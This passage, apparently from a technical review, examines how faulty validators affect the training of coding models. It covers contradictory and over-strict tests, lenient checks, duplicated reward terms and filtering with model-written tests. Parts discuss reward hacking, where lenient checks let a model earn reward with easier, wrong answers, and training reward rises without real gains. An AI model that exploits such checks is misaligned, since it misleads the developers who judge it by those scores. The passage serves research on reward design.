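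Other validators accepted any answer with a particular surface feature. The outcome depended on whether answers with the feature were usually better or worse than the rest, which Egashira and colleagues measured by averaging the true advantages of those answers. Accuracy plateaued when the feature was common in good answers, but ended at 0.6% when it was common in bad ones, compared with 85.6% with a correct validator. In some of the runs that collapsed, the false acceptance rate was very low when training began.

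J measured before training can mislead in either direction because the validator's error rates can change as training changes the model's outputs. A developer who calibrates a validator on the original model's outputs should grade fresh samples during training. Occasionally using a correct validator also helps. Doing so at one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required it at every second step.

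### Contradictions and tasks that nobody solves

If a task's checks contradict each other and all of them must pass, every attempt fails and every advantage is zero. The task wastes computing time but does not push the model in a wrong direction.

Tasks that are merely too hard for the model have the same effect. In the coding task pool behind *LEGO-RL* (2026), the model never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%, which left about 14% it could learn from. Developers often assume that the tasks a model never solves are too hard for now, and drop them.

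Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of Veritas, examined that assumption in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They used SWE-Gym, a collection of software bugs for training agents, whose tests come from the code changes people made to fix the bugs. Two language models looked for test conditions that might reject a correct fix. For each suspect condition, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report, and the suspicion counted only if the tests rejected that fix. A model still judged whether the alternative was reasonable, though two of the researchers independently reviewed 45 suspicions and both agreed with 33 of them.

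In a sample of 512 tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. These tests require something the task doesn't state, which makes the task nearly impossible rather than strictly contradictory, but the effect on the group of attempts is the same. Adding one missing sentence to a bug report raised the model's successes on that task from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

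The faulty tasks that the model never solved did little harm. They made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups with any differences to learn from. The faulty tasks it sometimes solved were more of a problem, since they made up 19.5% of the groups with differences, and filtering tasks by pass rate doesn't remove them.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
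|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Each figure for a trained model is an average over three runs. The scores from runs on original and audited tasks overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. The audited set also contained more hard tasks that the model could solve, so removing bad verdicts may explain only part of the gain.

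Partial credit changes how contradictory checks affect training. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the reward is the share of checks an attempt satisfies, provided that it breaks nothing that worked before. Attempts in a group can therefore still be ranked when every one of them fails some check. Suppose two of seven checks contradict each other, so that every attempt satisfies exactly one of them. The pair adds the same amount to each reward, subtracting the group average removes that amount, and the model can learn from the other five checks. If an attempt can fail both, the reward pushes the model towards whichever of the two is easier to satisfy.

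### Over-strict checks

An over-strict check that rejects every answer provides no training signal, just like a check with contradictory requirements. A check that accepts only one form of correct answer trains the model to produce that form. For example, a model trained against the original Markdown check in CCTU would learn to include a heading, a list and bold type even when the answer is a name.

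Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a real case in pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The bug report asked for a warning that a certain kind of input would no longer work, but did not specify the wording. The hidden test required the library developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the official sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. The training update therefore favoured recalling that sentence over fixing the bug.

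The researchers removed the suspect conditions from 20 such tasks and reran the tests. This time, 30% of the attempts that had earned no reward passed.

### Lenient checks

If a lenient check accepts something easier than doing the task, and the model sometimes produces it, training will make it more common. There may be nothing for training to reinforce, however, if the model's wrong answers pass only by accident.

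*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on MBPP's three tests per problem with training on roughly a hundred automatically generated tests for the same problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The wrong answers that the weaker tests accepted did not become more common over 800 training steps.

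Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a similar result with agents. About a quarter of the patches that passed their audited tests were wrong. New tests that caught a quarter of these wrong patches lowered the training reward by 13 points on the affected tasks but had no detectable effect on the held-out benchmarks. The lack of a benchmark effect is weak reassurance, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches and would not show an improvement of this kind.

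Both studies show that training reward is a bad measure of a validator's quality. In each, the more lenient tests gave higher reward but did not produce better models.

### Duplicated checks in a summed reward

A duplicated check counts twice in a summed reward, and comparing attempts within a group can magnify that extra weight. Suppose a task has seven checks, and one attempt is too long while another lacks a final full stop. Each passes six checks, so neither has an advantage. If another of the seven checks also counts words, the long attempt passes only five. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns this one-check difference into an advantage of −1 for the long attempt and +1 for the other.

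Changing the divisor doesn't stop a requirement from being counted twice. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) replaces the standard deviation with a quantity based on the correlations between the parts of the reward, so that parts with large numerical ranges no longer dominate the total. The method raised accuracy on several coding benchmarks. But the divisor is still the same for every attempt in a group, and the weighted sum in the numerator, where the double counting occurs, is unchanged.

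Overlap can also be deliberate, as it is in their own reward. A program earns 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without an error and 0.60 for passing every test. Somebody chose these weights, unlike in the case of the accidental word count. Any program that passes the tests has already met the first three conditions, so those checks would be redundant if a program had to pass all four. Because the reward adds the scores instead, the earlier checks give a weak model credit for partial progress.

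Accidentally repeating a requirement can also defeat a precaution used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which concerns written rubrics rather than code, proposes leaving out some criteria at random so that the model can't adapt to any one of them. If each criterion has a 30% chance of being left out and three express the same requirement, all three are left out only 2.7% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together solves this, and would work equally well for checks in code.

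### Filtering training examples with model-written tests

In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate only the solutions that the validator passes. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, using programming problems, solutions and tests that were all written by the language model DeepSeek-V3. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of the examples that passed, along with a fixed set of public examples, and averaged the results over three runs.

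The usual rule keeps a solution only if it passes every test. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the trained model's accuracy by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. Each added test removed a disproportionate number of hard problems, so the remaining set became easier. That matters because, in a separate comparison, models trained on a harder mix of problems scored 6 points higher than models trained on an easier one.

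The rule also discarded many solutions that were probably correct. Programmers wrote their own tests for 300 of the Python examples, and 49% of the solutions that failed the model's tests passed the junior programmers' tests. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.07, compared with 0.77 between the junior and senior programmers' tests. The model's tests were also too lenient. The programmers judged only 21% of the test sets both correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete.

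Gureja and colleagues then kept solutions that passed only part of their tests. Thresholds between 60% and 80% gave better results than 100% in most programming languages. But the benefit depended on the tests. On a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% raised the score by about 1 point when the model had written its tests after seeing a solution and been told to look for untested cases. It lowered the score by half a point when the model had written them from the problem statement alone. When tests are weak, a solution that fails one is more likely to be wrong.

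Correctness still matters. On the same problems, training on solutions that mostly passed gave 3 points more than training on solutions that mostly failed. Relaxing the threshold brings back hard problems as well as letting in imperfect solutions, so some of its benefit probably comes from having those problems in the training data.

Lowering the threshold can't recover a type of answer that a faulty check always rejects. Li and colleagues require a response to pass a separate function for each constraint, and they keep a function only if it is right on at least five of six model-written test cases. If a function wrongly rejects a correct reply in an unusual format but gets the other five cases right, it is kept, and every reply in that format is removed from the positive examples. A developer can't see this in the filtered data, so it is worth reading a sample of the rejected replies.
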